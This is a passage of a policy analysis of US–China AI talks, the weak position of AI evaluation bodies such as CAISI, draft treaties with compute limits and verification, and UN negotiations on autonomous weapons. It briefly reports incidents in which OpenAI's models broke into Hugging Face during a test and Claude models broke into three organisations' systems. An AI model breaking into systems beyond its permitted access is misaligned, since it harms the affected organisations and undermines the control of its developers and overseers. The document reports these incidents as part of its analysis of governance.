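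The fourth condition holds up best under pressure, because governments that distrust each other still need somebody to do the technical work. Iran and the United States included inspectors in their 2026 memorandum for that reason, and AI evaluation bodies could become necessary in the same way. But this condition gives experts a role only after governments decide they want an agreement. Experts can prepare by settling their methods before then. The Geneva scientists had to agree on a monitoring system using data from one explosion, and when better data came, they had no common rule for interpreting it.

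## AI evaluation bodies in the US–China talks

American and Chinese AI evaluators have had less contact than the seismologists of 1958. US officials, including CAISI's, have not engaged seriously with Chinese AI safety researchers, even at international meetings both attended, according to Asia Society. The two governments still agreed in September 2026 to warn each other about AI incidents, which will require someone to define what counts as an incident.

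### What the evaluation bodies can do

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI all let CAISI examine their most capable models, and any of the companies can stop. Suppose an agreement with China depended on test results from all five. If each company independently had a 90% chance of still cooperating after a year, there would be only a 59% chance that all five were. In practice, one company's exit would give the others an excuse to leave, so CAISI might keep all five or lose several at once.

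The Energy Department has narrower expertise that matters for talks with a nuclear power. Since April 2024, its nuclear security agency and the national laboratories have tested, under Top Secret conditions, whether Anthropic's models could help someone build a nuclear or radiological weapon.

Britain's AI Security Institute also tests models with the companies' permission, and ministers decide what it works on. In February 2025 they replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The British and American bodies belong to an international network that nine countries and the EU launched in November 2024. Its members run the same tests on the same model and compare the results, which helps them see why laboratories get different scores. China does not belong to the network, which has no inspectors and can't oblige its members to do anything.

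China's nearest equivalent is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which appeared around the time of the Paris AI summit in February 2025. It is a network of existing institutions, including the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Tsinghua University's institute for AI governance. It does not test models itself, though several members do. It seems to be on good terms with Chinese developers, but Asia Society's analysts saw no sign that Chinese evaluators work inside companies as closely as CAISI's do. Some of its leading figures, such as the computer scientist Andrew Yao, have influence with officials, which may matter more in Beijing than a formal mandate.

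It is not obvious which institution would represent China if the two governments told their evaluators to meet. One candidate, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, is on a US trade blacklist. It might be easier to start with a Chinese document, such as the second version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, from September 2025. The framework grades risks by severity and covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control, so American testers would recognise much of it.

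### CAISI in 2026

Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became head of CAISI in April 2026. *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*, published by MeriTalk, cites Washington Post reporting that he left four days later, after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic, with which the administration was in a dispute. His successor, the former Energy Department official Chris Fall, left in July after three months, and the head of CAISI's parent agency became acting director. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) quotes a Commerce Department official as saying that Fall's appointment had always been interim. A Chinese counterpart who wanted a working relationship with the head of CAISI would still have had to start again twice between April and July.

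Removing the head of a national evaluation body took no vote, whereas the United States needed weeks of lobbying and a special session of the member states to remove José Bustani as head of the chemical weapons agency in 2002.

According to the Wall Street Journal, administration officials told CAISI in June to stop publishing its evaluations while the government implemented the president's new order on frontier models. No public evidence shows that officials disliked any particular finding, and they may only have wanted time to decide what should be secret. But being unable to publish does more damage to an evaluation body than to a regulator with legal powers, which can still fine companies. CAISI could then share its results only with its own government, which could ignore them or quote the convenient ones.

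In July, the White House launched another programme, Gold Eagle, to coordinate the repair of software flaws. Its announcement named the Commerce Department but not CAISI, according to CNBC reporting relayed by InternetUA's *Новий «цар» ШІ Трампа вже пішов у відставку* (2026). This is weak evidence that CAISI was excluded, since Commerce could still send CAISI's staff.

Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman, wants to make CAISI permanent by law. That would make CAISI harder to abolish, but it would not protect the director's job or its right to publish unless the law had clauses on both.

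### The talks from Geneva to Shenzhen

| Meeting | Who led | On the table | Left off it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | US security and State Department officials; China's Foreign Ministry | AI risk and safety in general | US export controls |
| Beijing, May 2026 | The two presidents, with Bessent speaking on AI | Keeping criminals and terrorists from using the strongest models | Chip sales |
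| New York and Washington, September 2026 | Bessent and He Lifeng, then the presidents | A regular dialogue and a channel for incidents | Chip export controls |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | The two presidents, with Bessent speaking on AI | Testing methods, human control, minimal safeguards | Unclear: Xi alluded to new US restrictions |

The Geneva delegations were mostly diplomats and security officials. Beijing put its Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania in charge, rather than the ministry's arms control department. American officials said beforehand that they would not negotiate export policy, but the Chinese delegation still complained about it.

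Two years later, Anthropic's new model, Mythos, helped to restart the talks. It had exposed serious flaws in widely used software, and banks were making urgent repairs. Bessent's Treasury was working with the 11 largest American banks on this, so he had a reason to care about AI risk besides his job as trade negotiator. At the time of the May summit, Lawder reported for Reuters that the two countries would set up a protocol to keep "non-state bad actors" from exploiting the most powerful models. Reuters had also learned that Washington had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy Nvidia's H200 chip. Bessent said he knew nothing about the approvals and that such decisions belonged to the Commerce Department.

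Beijing presented the new dialogue as a formal result of the summit, while Washington at first issued no matching statement. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University thought leaving chips to separate meetings might improve the atmosphere, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*.

The United States proposed an AI incident alert system to China on 20 September. The next day, Beijing had still not said whether it would accept (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*), but it accepted within a week. The White House fact sheet announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI, and the White House said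 that both sides had agreed to use it. *Urgent* (2026), an English report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, gave the same two results but still called the technology artificial intelligence.

China's Commerce Ministry said that the two sides held their first AI dialogue during the September trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, in the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News, reports that He Lifeng and Bessent chaired it and gives 27 November as the date of the next round. By early December, no account of that round or list of attendees had appeared. It may have been postponed. The Chinese ministry complained on 19 November about a series of new American restrictions, according to Global Times' *China, US maintain trade communication at all levels*, though the two countries' trade council did meet that month.

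In Shenzhen, Trump and Xi agreed that some minimal safeguards for AI would be good. When asked what these were, Trump said they had not gone into definitions, according to Realitatea's *Trump a dezvăluit ce a discutat cu Xi Jinping între patru ochi*, which draws on Reuters.

### Would legal power have helped the evaluators?

Asia Society's analysts attribute the limited results to what they call the expertise-authority gap. In both countries, the people who know most about testing frontier models usually have no authority to give orders, while the officials who have it lack the skill to evaluate the models. The analysts argue that leaders get "a channel, not a process" when they endorse talks without closing this gap.

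As of 17 November, neither government had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Defining a reportable incident is the kind of work that evaluators do. Somebody would have to set a rule for whether Washington should tell Beijing about an event like the one in July, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test. The rule could depend, for instance, on the number of systems affected or on whether the developer had lost control of the model. But the channel is very new, and both governments may prefer to keep it vague, since a vague duty to warn is easier to ignore.

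The argument is weaker on Geneva. The analysts attribute the end of the 2024 channel mainly to generalist diplomats running it, but the change of administration is a simpler explanation. The new administration also eliminated the State Department's technology envoy and, in 2025, removed "safety" from the name of the US AI Safety Institute, which became CAISI. Putting the institute's experts on the Geneva delegation would probably not have saved the channel.

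China offers a rough test of whether legal power gives an evaluator more say. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) can require tests before a company releases a model, and Cai Qi, one of Xi's closest aides, sits on the party commission above it. The CAC had a seat in Geneva but has not visibly led any of the talks. He Lifeng, who has led talks, oversees finance and trade. As far as outsiders can tell, the CAC's strong powers at home gave it no more control of the negotiations than CAISI had.

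The bank supervisors who negotiated the Basel accord ran their own talks, largely because they threatened to close New York and London to foreign banks. The US Commerce Department's export control officials have comparable power over AI chips. Washington has used that power mainly by refusing to discuss it, so the officials with the most to trade have been outside the AI talks. The power to license American models would give less leverage with China, which already limits the use of foreign models at home.

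If CAISI could block the release of a dangerous model, the United States could promise China that no American company would release an untested one. Today it can promise only to ask companies not to. The power to block releases would make the evaluators more important in carrying out an agreement, and perhaps in drafting it, but it would also give the White House a stronger reason to control them. The administration removed the head of an advisory body within four days, and it would be unlikely to take less interest in who ran a licensing agency.

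The gap is therefore a better explanation for why the September agreement contains so little than for who negotiated. Bessent got the job because the AI talks grew out of the trade talks he already led, and a more powerful CAISI would not have changed that.

### Who put testing on the agenda

Because trade officials are in charge and the AI dialogue is part of the trade consultations, evaluators seem to have no direct role. They could still be influencing the talks if the negotiators have adopted their ideas. American officials' description of the subject changed over the year. In May, Bessent talked about keeping models away from criminals and terrorists. By 10 November, his prepared remarks were about exchanging methods for testing models before their release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

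That remark is the best evidence of the evaluators' influence, but it comes from a speech, and neither the White House's nor Xinhua's account of the September agreement mentions testing. Two weeks after the speech, Gilad Abiri (2026), in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, was still proposing that the dialogue next take up what developers must do before releasing a system. An exchange of methods would also fall well short of such requirements, because it would not oblige any developer to use those methods.

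Bessent may have got the idea of testing models before release from the companies. He said in May that the government was consulting Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, which he called "very good partners". The idea's history is weak evidence that the evaluators also had some influence. Several leading companies agreed to let governments test models before release at the Bletchley Park summit of 2023, where Britain and the United States announced their institutes. After three years of such testing, it sounds like ordinary practice, and a Treasury secretary can propose it without explaining it. If that is how it reached his speech, the evaluators shaped the agenda without being invited to the talks. The attendance list for the next round would be better evidence of their influence. Asia Society's analysts suggested watching whether Zeng Yi, who heads a government-backed AI safety institute in Beijing,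 attends, as a sign of how seriously China takes the technical side.

Sharing test methods is hard because many of the people involved want to keep them secret. Under the June order, American security agencies are to develop a classified benchmark of how good a model is at cyberattacks. They want it classified because the threshold could reveal what the United States can do in that field. But two countries can't use a common threshold for alerts if one of them won't disclose its own. Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, told Semafor that a dialogue with China would probably involve the theft of intellectual property. Chinese researchers argue that nobody can judge a model's safety without access to it, but to people in Washington that sounds like a request for American technology.

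Hacking prompted the ministers to meet in May, but weapons of mass destruction may be an easier subject. Neither government wants a terrorist group to get help with a pathogen, whereas each suspects the other of attacking its networks. Evaluators on both sides could compare how they check whether a model refuses such help, and they would not have to hand over the model to do so. The most useful tests contain the dangerous information they are meant to detect, so the evaluators would probably begin by sharing procedures and summary results.

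### The American lead and Chinese suspicion

Bessent's claim that the talks are possible because the United States is ahead has some logic. A country that is behind has more to gain from rules that slow the leader, and the leader can ask for better terms because it can do without a deal.

But the lead can't explain why talks got further in 2026 than in 2024, since the United States was ahead both times. A lead hasn't reliably produced agreements in the past either. The Soviet Union rejected American proposals for international control of atomic energy in 1946, when only the United States had the bomb, and the two countries first limited their long-range missiles in 1972, when they were close to parity. Mythos explains the timing better, because it made both governments worry at the same moment that criminals would use such a model against their banks.

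The claim is also awkward for American evaluators. If the lead makes the talks possible, protecting it comes first, and any safety measure that slows American companies looks like a threat to both the companies and the talks. Trump gave a similar reason in September for his reluctance to add guardrails.

Many people in Beijing have drawn a different conclusion from the American lead. China Daily's *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* (2026), an editorial in the state newspaper, supported the dialogue but accused Washington of contradicting itself by calling for cooperation while restricting technology exports. Suspicion is greatest when Americans propose slowing AI development. DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı* reports that several prominent Chinese experts rejected the idea at a forum in Hong Kong, after the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI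 published essays on 30 November urging more caution. Gong Ke, who runs a Chinese institute for AI strategy, said that evidence and the market should set the pace, rather than appeals from powerful people with their own interests.

He had a point about the interests. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was at the same time asking Congress for three laws to limit China's access to chips and chipmaking machines, according to HK01's *黃仁勳國會作供、美國警告在華營商風險*. Amodei may sincerely believe that both steps make the world safer, but from Beijing's perspective, together they would still preserve an American lead. If the United States is six months ahead and both countries stop for a year, it is still six months ahead when they resume, and China has lost a year in which it might have caught up.

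The same Chinese experts did not dismiss the dangers. Xue Lan, who chairs a national expert committee on AI governance, said that AI systems were already helping to build their successors. Gong wanted to treat AI like civil aviation, with safety standards and mandatory incident reporting. Bessent has proposed discussing roughly the same measures, and they are work for evaluators. A joint pause would meet strong resistance in Beijing even if someone could verify it, but shared incident reporting might not.

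Chips are formally off the agenda of the AI dialogue, but in practice the dialogue is still exposed to the most bitter dispute between the two countries. Just before the Shenzhen summit, Washington restricted the computing power that Chinese companies can rent abroad. A week after the summit, the administration proposed a 20% tariff on Chinese goods and threatened 40% if trade talks failed. The AI dialogue is part of those talks. If they break down, either side could easily retaliate by canceling the next AI session, since neither country's exports depend on it.

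### What a verified agreement would need

The two countries can exchange test methods without verification, because neither side gives up anything that the other must check, but an agreement to limit what companies train or release would need to be verified. Two research groups published designs for such an agreement in 2025, with very different roles for evaluators.

*International Agreements on AI Safety*, by Rebecca Scholefield, Samuel Martin and Otto Barten, reviews earlier proposals and proposes a conditional AI safety treaty, under which companies could continue developing large models unless audits found unacceptable risks. Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that regards superintelligent AI as a threat to human survival, drafted *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*,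 which would stop development beyond a fixed level until it could continue safely.

| | Conditional AI safety treaty | Agreement on superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | An amount of computing above which development needs strict oversight | No training above 10²⁴ operations; monitoring from 10²² |
| Who sets it | The treaty, with room to adapt as research advances | The agreement, with later revision by its own bodies |
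| Who inspects | Auditors of models, security and company governance, under a network of AI safety institutes | A new international technical body, which also tracks chips |
| Who decides | The network of institutes, which could order a pause | An executive council of governments, starting with the United States and China |

Both designs measure a model by the number of arithmetic operations used to train it, because inspectors can estimate that from the number of chips and the time they ran. An H100, the Nvidia chip that companies commonly used in 2023, manages roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in real training. The superintelligence draft would require anyone with more than the equivalent of 16 such chips in one place to register them. Sixteen chips would need

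10²⁴ ÷ (16 × 4 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 1.6 × 10⁸ seconds

or about five years, to reach the limit. A hidden cluster of 1,000 chips would reach it in a month. The limit is strict. By outside estimates, OpenAI used about twenty times as much computing to train GPT-4, which it released in 2023. It will also become less reliable with time, since better training methods get more ability out of the same number of operations, a weakness that Scher and colleagues acknowledge.

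Under the conditional treaty, an institute that found a model too dangerous could help stop its development in all member countries, a power CAISI lacks. But the design relies on institutes to report such findings even when their own governments would rather they didn't, and CAISI's experience in 2026 makes that hard to assume. The existing network of institutes also excludes China, whose closest equivalent is not a government agency, so there is not yet a network that both the United States and China could accept to order the pause.

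The superintelligence draft gives the evaluators a smaller role. They would work for an international body, much as nuclear inspectors work for the IAEA, and governments would make the political decisions. No president could unilaterally dismiss an inspector. The weak point would instead be the council. While it has only two members, neither can outvote the other, so it could hardly find the United States or China in breach without that country's consent. A country that discovered cheating would have to resort to sanctions or resume its own programme. Both countries have a reason to keep the council small, because a larger one could outvote either of them.

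Both designs depend on knowing where the chips are, a subject the two governments have kept out of their talks. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that by the end of 2027 American chips will still provide about 65% of China's AI computing, and that Chinese companies will rent nearly half of that 65% abroad, HK01 reports. Even a complete count inside China would then miss roughly 30% of the country's AI computing, so Malaysia or Singapore might have to admit inspectors too. One of Amodei's three bills would require exported chips to confirm their location. The same technology could help inspectors verify a treaty, but Beijing would have to accept a tracking system that Congress is considering as a way to enforce controls against China.

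The obstacle is more political than technical. Chips stayed off the agenda partly so that the talks could happen, and adding them would give Beijing an opening to demand more chips. Chip counting is necessary for an agreement to limit training, though not for a modest agreement on incidents.

### Spies and company staff as substitutes

Governments could try to verify an agreement without public evaluators. The missile agreements of 1972 relied on each country's own satellites rather than on inspectors, because missile silos are large and don't move. The biggest AI data centres are also visible from space, but a cluster of 1,000 H100s is hard to spot because it needs little more than a megawatt of power and fits inside an ordinary industrial building. Satellite images also can't show whether the chips in a known data centre are training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions,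 though informants and intercepted messages might reveal this.

Intelligence is most useful for deciding where inspectors should look, which is how the superintelligence draft uses it. It is a poor replacement for inspectors because an agency usually can't show the other side its evidence without revealing how it got it. In Iraq, inspectors openly examined governments' claims about aluminium tubes and uranium from Niger and discredited them. The US National Security Agency, which has far more influence in Washington than CAISI, wants a large part in assessing models. But it also breaks into foreign networks, so Chinese officials would have good reason to treat its evaluators as spies.

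Company staff know the models better than any government does, but they have an obvious interest in the results of evaluations. The White House has nevertheless given them much of the work under an agreement with six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Each company is to form an internal safety team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026, according to TNOnline's *EUA*. Mediafax's *Casa Albă stabilește termene pentru companiile AI care au semnat acordul* reports that minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, and that independent board committees are to meet by then to review whether their companies have kept their promises. The companies will coordinate through their own association, the Frontier Model Forum.

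Outside auditors are better than self-assessment, even if the company pays them. They might satisfy Washington, which can summon the company's executives and threaten them with regulation. China, which can do neither, would be asked to trust an American auditor hired by an American company whose chief executive may be lobbying for tighter controls on China. Washington would have the same objection to an auditor hired by a Chinese developer.

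In July, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed an independent standards body for frontier AI modelled on FINRA, the private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers. FINRA can fine its members and expel them from the business, and a government agency supervises it. Such a body could pay for skilled testers more easily than CAISI can, and would be harder for a president to silence. But it would still be an American institution funded by American companies, so Beijing would need to send its own people or agree on inspectors from elsewhere.

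## Civilian actors in talks on military AI

The EU's AI Office can ask Anthropic how its Claude models broke into three organisations' systems, but not how an army uses Claude in a war, because the EU AI Act excludes AI sold or used only for military, defence or national security purposes. The EU's founding treaties leave national security to member governments, so the exclusion was hard to avoid. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 members, also exempted national defence from its AI convention, which opened for signature in 2024. Its statute has excluded defence matters from its work since 1949.

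Armed forces have their own experts. The US Defense Department, for example, tests its own autonomous weapons and has its own lawyers review them. Foreign and defence ministries therefore represent governments in talks on military AI. Most of the other participants come from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and campaign groups, which have no weapons and cannot impose fines.

### The consensus rule in Geneva

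An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a person approving the strike. Many drones in Ukraine already steer themselves over the last 500 metres, according to Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026). Such a drone is not fully autonomous if a person picked the target.

Since 2014, governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its 128 member countries decide by consensus, so one country can stop a proposal that all the others support. If each member independently had a 99% chance of accepting a text, the chance that all of them would accept it is only 28%. Large military powers will hold out alone, which small countries rarely do. In 2021, Russia, the United States, India and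 Israel did the most to prevent negotiations on binding rules, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021).

The rule also weakens texts before anyone formally blocks them. In September 2026 a group of government experts finished three years of work on the possible contents of an agreement. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that Russia, the United States and others insisted on cuts. The final version lost its references to ethics, to the design and development of weapons, and to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, four properties that a civilian testing body would know how to assess.

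The CCW's members met in November to decide what to do with the experts' work. Austria, Brazil, Mexico and four other countries proposed negotiating binding rules, and nearly 100 countries supported that aim. The ICRC wanted the rules within a year. The United States had proposed spending five years on non-binding guidelines. IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules* reports that Russia held up the first day by demanding that observers, including the EU, speak only at the end, and that no other country backed this demand.

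At 4:30 a.m. on Saturday 21 November, the delegates announced a compromise. The expert group has two years to develop an international instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* explains that the mandate uses "develop" because some delegations had objected to "negotiate". The new mandate is progress, because the previous one called only for "a set of elements of an instrument". Its timetable is also much closer to the ICRC's than to the United States'. But leaving the legal force open helps opponents of a treaty, because they can still block a binding text in 2028.

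### The arguments over a treaty

The United States argues that the law of war already requires commanders to distinguish civilians from fighters, avoid disproportionate harm and take precautions. It also says no single standard of control suits every weapon. A ship's defence against incoming drones may need less human input than a weapon circling over a city, and a fixed rule could handicap forces whose enemies ignore it. In March 2026, American delegates rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care", according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026).

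The same article describes the main difficulty with a flexible standard, which is that operators may rush their reviews. Early in the Gaza war, Israeli operators reportedly spent about 20 seconds on each target suggested by an AI system called Lavender, which was wrong about 10% of the time. At that speed, one person could approve about 180 targets an hour, about 18 of them mistaken. American doctrine differs from Israel's, but any army with a long list of targets will be tempted to hurry.

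Russia also considers existing law sufficient, and insists that each country may decide how its commanders exercise control. It argues that autonomous weapons could protect civilians better because machines don't get tired or frightened. Its conduct in Ukraine does little to support this argument. The Lieber Institute's *No New Rules Needed* (2026) reports that short-range drones killed 577 civilians and injured 3,288 there in 2025. Some Russian drones trail a fibre-optic cable that keeps the operator in control until impact, and operators have used them to hunt civilians. A rule requiring human control would not have stopped those attacks, because the operators intended them.

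Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons mostly want to ban those that target people or whose effects nobody can predict, and to limit the rest. On 29 October, 163 countries voted in a UN General Assembly committee for negotiations. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against, and China was among nine that abstained, according to Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"*. China says it favours a binding agreement once conditions are ripe, which commits it to very little.

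The United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* records that the United States did not oppose a similar resolution in 2023. That resolution mainly asked for a report, so the American vote changed partly because the later text was stronger.

### Voluntary promises

Governments that can't agree on law can still make political promises. The Netherlands and South Korea started the Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) summits for this purpose.

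| Summit | Countries endorsing the text | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, 2023 | More than 50 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, 2024 | More than 60 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, 2026 | 45 | No | No |

Only 35 of the 85 countries at the 2026 summit endorsed its declaration on the day, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*. The Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) later listed 45 countries. The declaration affirms human responsibility for AI-powered weapons and encourages testing, training and clear chains of command. It asks countries to share information about their oversight only where this is consistent with national security. The burden of complying therefore does not easily explain why the United States did not sign. At the first summit, the United States had issued its own non-binding declaration, which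 called on countries to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons.

Presidents have made similar promises directly. In Lima on 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House, and the official Chinese summary included the same point. It was the first such understanding between the two countries, but neither had to change anything it was known to be doing, and they arranged no way to verify compliance. According to BusinessLIVE's *Humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms, Biden and Xi agree* (2024), the US–China talks on AI that May are not believed to have covered the subject, so the technical officials who attended probably had little to do with the understanding.

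The Shenzhen understanding of 19 November 2026 covers more decisions but is less precise. Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans "should always be involved" in military decisions made by AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". Being involved could mean choosing the target or pressing a button after 20 seconds. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) says Xinhua reported only that Xi had called for keeping AI under human control.

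Trump and Xi also issued a declaration with Vladimir Putin that day. It repeated that nobody can win a nuclear war, but *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks* (Ozimek, 2026) does not list AI among the declaration's subjects. In Geneva, meanwhile, American diplomats were resisting a binding rule on human control. The two positions are compatible if Washington is willing to state the principle but not to let other countries define or enforce it.

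### What the Red Cross contributes

The Geneva Conventions, which almost every country has accepted, give the ICRC a formal role in protecting war victims. A government can dismiss a campaign group as uninformed or partisan more easily than it can dismiss the organisation that visits its captured soldiers. The ICRC also works in nearly every armed conflict. Its delegate told the CCW conference in 2021 that staff saw daily what conventional weapons did to civilians in cities (ICRC, 2021).

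Combining medical evidence with military analysis worked well against landmines. ICRC surgeons had treated thousands of the wounded, and their records showed how many were farmers and children. In 1996 the ICRC also published a study of 26 conflicts, which concluded that antipersonnel mines had rarely made much military difference. Dozens of military officers endorsed it. The study addressed the generals' argument that mines were militarily useful, which the medical evidence could not do.

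The ICRC has less field evidence on autonomous weapons. Activists say that armies have used them in a few places but not widely, and investigators often can't tell how much of a decision a human made. So the ICRC relies more on legal argument. For instance, the law forbids attacking a soldier who is surrendering or badly wounded, and the ICRC warned the expert group that autonomous weapons aimed at people could break that rule (ICRC, 2026). A weapon using a camera might correctly identify a soldier's uniform but fail to recognize that he is dropping his rifle to surrender.

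Campaigners can sometimes win a ban on a weapon before it has victims. In 1995 the CCW's members agreed by consensus to prohibit lasers designed to blind people, before any army had used them widely. The ICRC had prepared for this by bringing together eye doctors, lawyers and weapons experts. But armies had little need for blinding lasers, whereas they increasingly want weapons that keep working when an enemy jams the link to the operator.

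### Leaving the forum: landmines and cluster munitions

In May 1996 the CCW's members tightened their rules on landmines but could not agree on a ban. That October, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited willing governments to return to Ottawa in December 1997 to sign one. Campaigners helped plan the talks and attended them. At the drafting conference in Oslo, a two-thirds majority could adopt the text, so no country had a veto. The United States asked for an exception for Korea and a delay, got neither, and did not join. In December 122 countries signed.

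Norway used the same method for cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area. After CCW members again failed to agree on negotiations, Norway began separate talks in 2007, and 94 countries signed a ban in December 2008. Its supporters made one important concession by allowing members to fight alongside allies that still use the weapons.

Changing the forum produced much stronger texts, but the United States, Russia and China joined neither treaty. Whether the stronger text is worth their absence depends on how much of the harm the treaty's members cause. Suppose a weak agreement that every army accepts would prevent 10% of the harm from a weapon, while a strict treaty would prevent 80% of the harm its members cause and none of the rest. The strict treaty does more good if its members cause more than an eighth of the harm. If stigma also leads outsiders to cause 5% less harm,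 that threshold falls to a fifteenth.

Landmines met this condition. Angola, Cambodia and Mozambique, three of the most heavily mined countries, signed the mine ban treaty in 1997, and its members have since destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines. The treaties also affected some countries that had not joined. Textron, the last American maker of cluster munitions, stopped producing them in 2016, citing falling orders and the political climate.

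War has weakened the treaties banning cluster munitions and antipersonnel mines. The United States began sending Ukraine cluster munitions in 2023 and antipersonnel mines in 2024. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have left the landmine treaty because they fear Russia, which never joined it. A ban that the main military powers have not joined is least secure where one of those powers threatens its members.

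### Would the same move work for AI?

Few of the countries most likely to use autonomous weapons are asking for a treaty on them. The United States, Russia and Israel would almost certainly stay out, and Ukraine probably would too. In that respect, the 2017 nuclear ban treaty is a closer precedent than the landmine ban. Supporters adopted it by 122 votes to 1 at a UN conference, but no country with nuclear weapons has joined it.

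Even so, the possibility of a separate treaty may help the majority get better terms inside the CCW, because it gives them an alternative to a weak text. The United States and Russia have both warned against moving the talks elsewhere, which suggests they would rather not face such a treaty. Fear of one may have helped shorten the American five years to two, though no public evidence confirms this. The majority would still have to be willing to leave. A breakaway conference has no veto, but Washington could threaten its participants one by one, as it did before the shipping vote.

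Autonomous weapons would be harder to inspect than mines were. A government can blow up its stockpile of mines in front of witnesses, but a drone that waits for permission to fire and one that doesn't may differ only in a software setting, which an army could change after the inspector leaves. The CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), the draft that the experts discussed in 2026, left each country to review its own weapons and encouraged only a voluntary exchange of practices, subject to national security and trade secrets. Türkiye went further in September, stating for the record that nothing in the experts' report should require anyone to share source code or training data, according to a United Nations transcript.

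The landmine treaty has no standing inspectorate either. Members report on their stockpiles, and campaigners publish a yearly survey of who is keeping to the ban. They can do this because mines stay in the ground and injure people in ways that doctors recognise. The wreckage of a drone seldom shows whether a person approved the strike. Protected records of each approval could show it, if armies kept them and let outsiders read them. In September the experts dropped the reference to traceability, which could have been a basis for requiring such records. A ban on selling weapons designed to hunt people might be easier to monitor, since manufacturers have to tell buyers what their products do.

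Companies can refuse to supply the software, a form of control that campaigners against mines lacked. Anthropic tried this in early 2026, when the Pentagon wanted it to drop its ban on using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Amodei refused, saying that current systems were not reliable enough for such weapons. The government then labelled the company a "supply chain risk", and within hours OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon (Varella, 2026, *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*). The US military meanwhile kept using Claude in its war on Iran.

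One company's refusal therefore achieves little if a competitor will take the contract. But OpenAI's agreement reportedly bars its AI from independently directing autonomous weapons wherever law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. That makes the diplomats' work more relevant, because the clause would apply to many more weapons if the United States ever accepted a binding rule on human control. Within weeks of the dispute, American delegates in Geneva were refusing the term "human control".

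### How much influence civilian actors have had

The ICRC and the campaigns attend the Geneva talks as observers, and Russia keeps trying to restrict them. In November 2024, Russia would accept the rules of procedure only with limits on observers, so the CCW's annual meeting took place informally (Varella, 2024, *CCW Report, Vol. 12, No. 4*). The following year's meeting lasted 31 minutes. In March 2026, the expert group held two evening consultations without civil society, though its Dutch chair had arranged a separate online session for observers that January.

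Civilian actors have a much stronger influence on the agenda. In 2023 the ICRC's president and the UN secretary-general jointly called for a treaty by the end of 2026. Governments missed the deadline, but delegates kept citing it. Campaigners had been asking for binding rules since 2013, before the Geneva talks began. The growth in support for such rules is harder to credit to civilian actors, because drones were also killing more civilians every year.

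The clearest evidence of civilian influence on the text comes from September 2025, when the expert group spent part of a session on the ICRC's wording about how autonomous weapons select and attack targets (Varella 2025, *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*). The final report describes these weapons and affirms that complying with the law requires human judgement and control. But the ICRC could not protect the passages that Russia and the United States wanted to remove, and neither it nor the campaigns got the decision they wanted in November. They had far more effect on decisions about landmines and cluster munitions, where friendly governments ran the talks and no opponent had a veto.

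Civilian actors help carry out those two treaties by clearing mines, treating survivors and reporting violations. They have no comparable work on autonomous weapons yet because there is no agreement to carry out.

AI regulators and evaluation bodies have no visible influence of any of the five kinds in these talks. Some could be useful, since they already test whether models behave reliably in unfamiliar situations. The expert group's previous mandate called for "expertise on legal, military, and technological aspects", so a government could have put a civilian model tester on its delegation without changing any law. But the tester would have spoken for that government and needed its armed forces' permission to discuss a real weapon.
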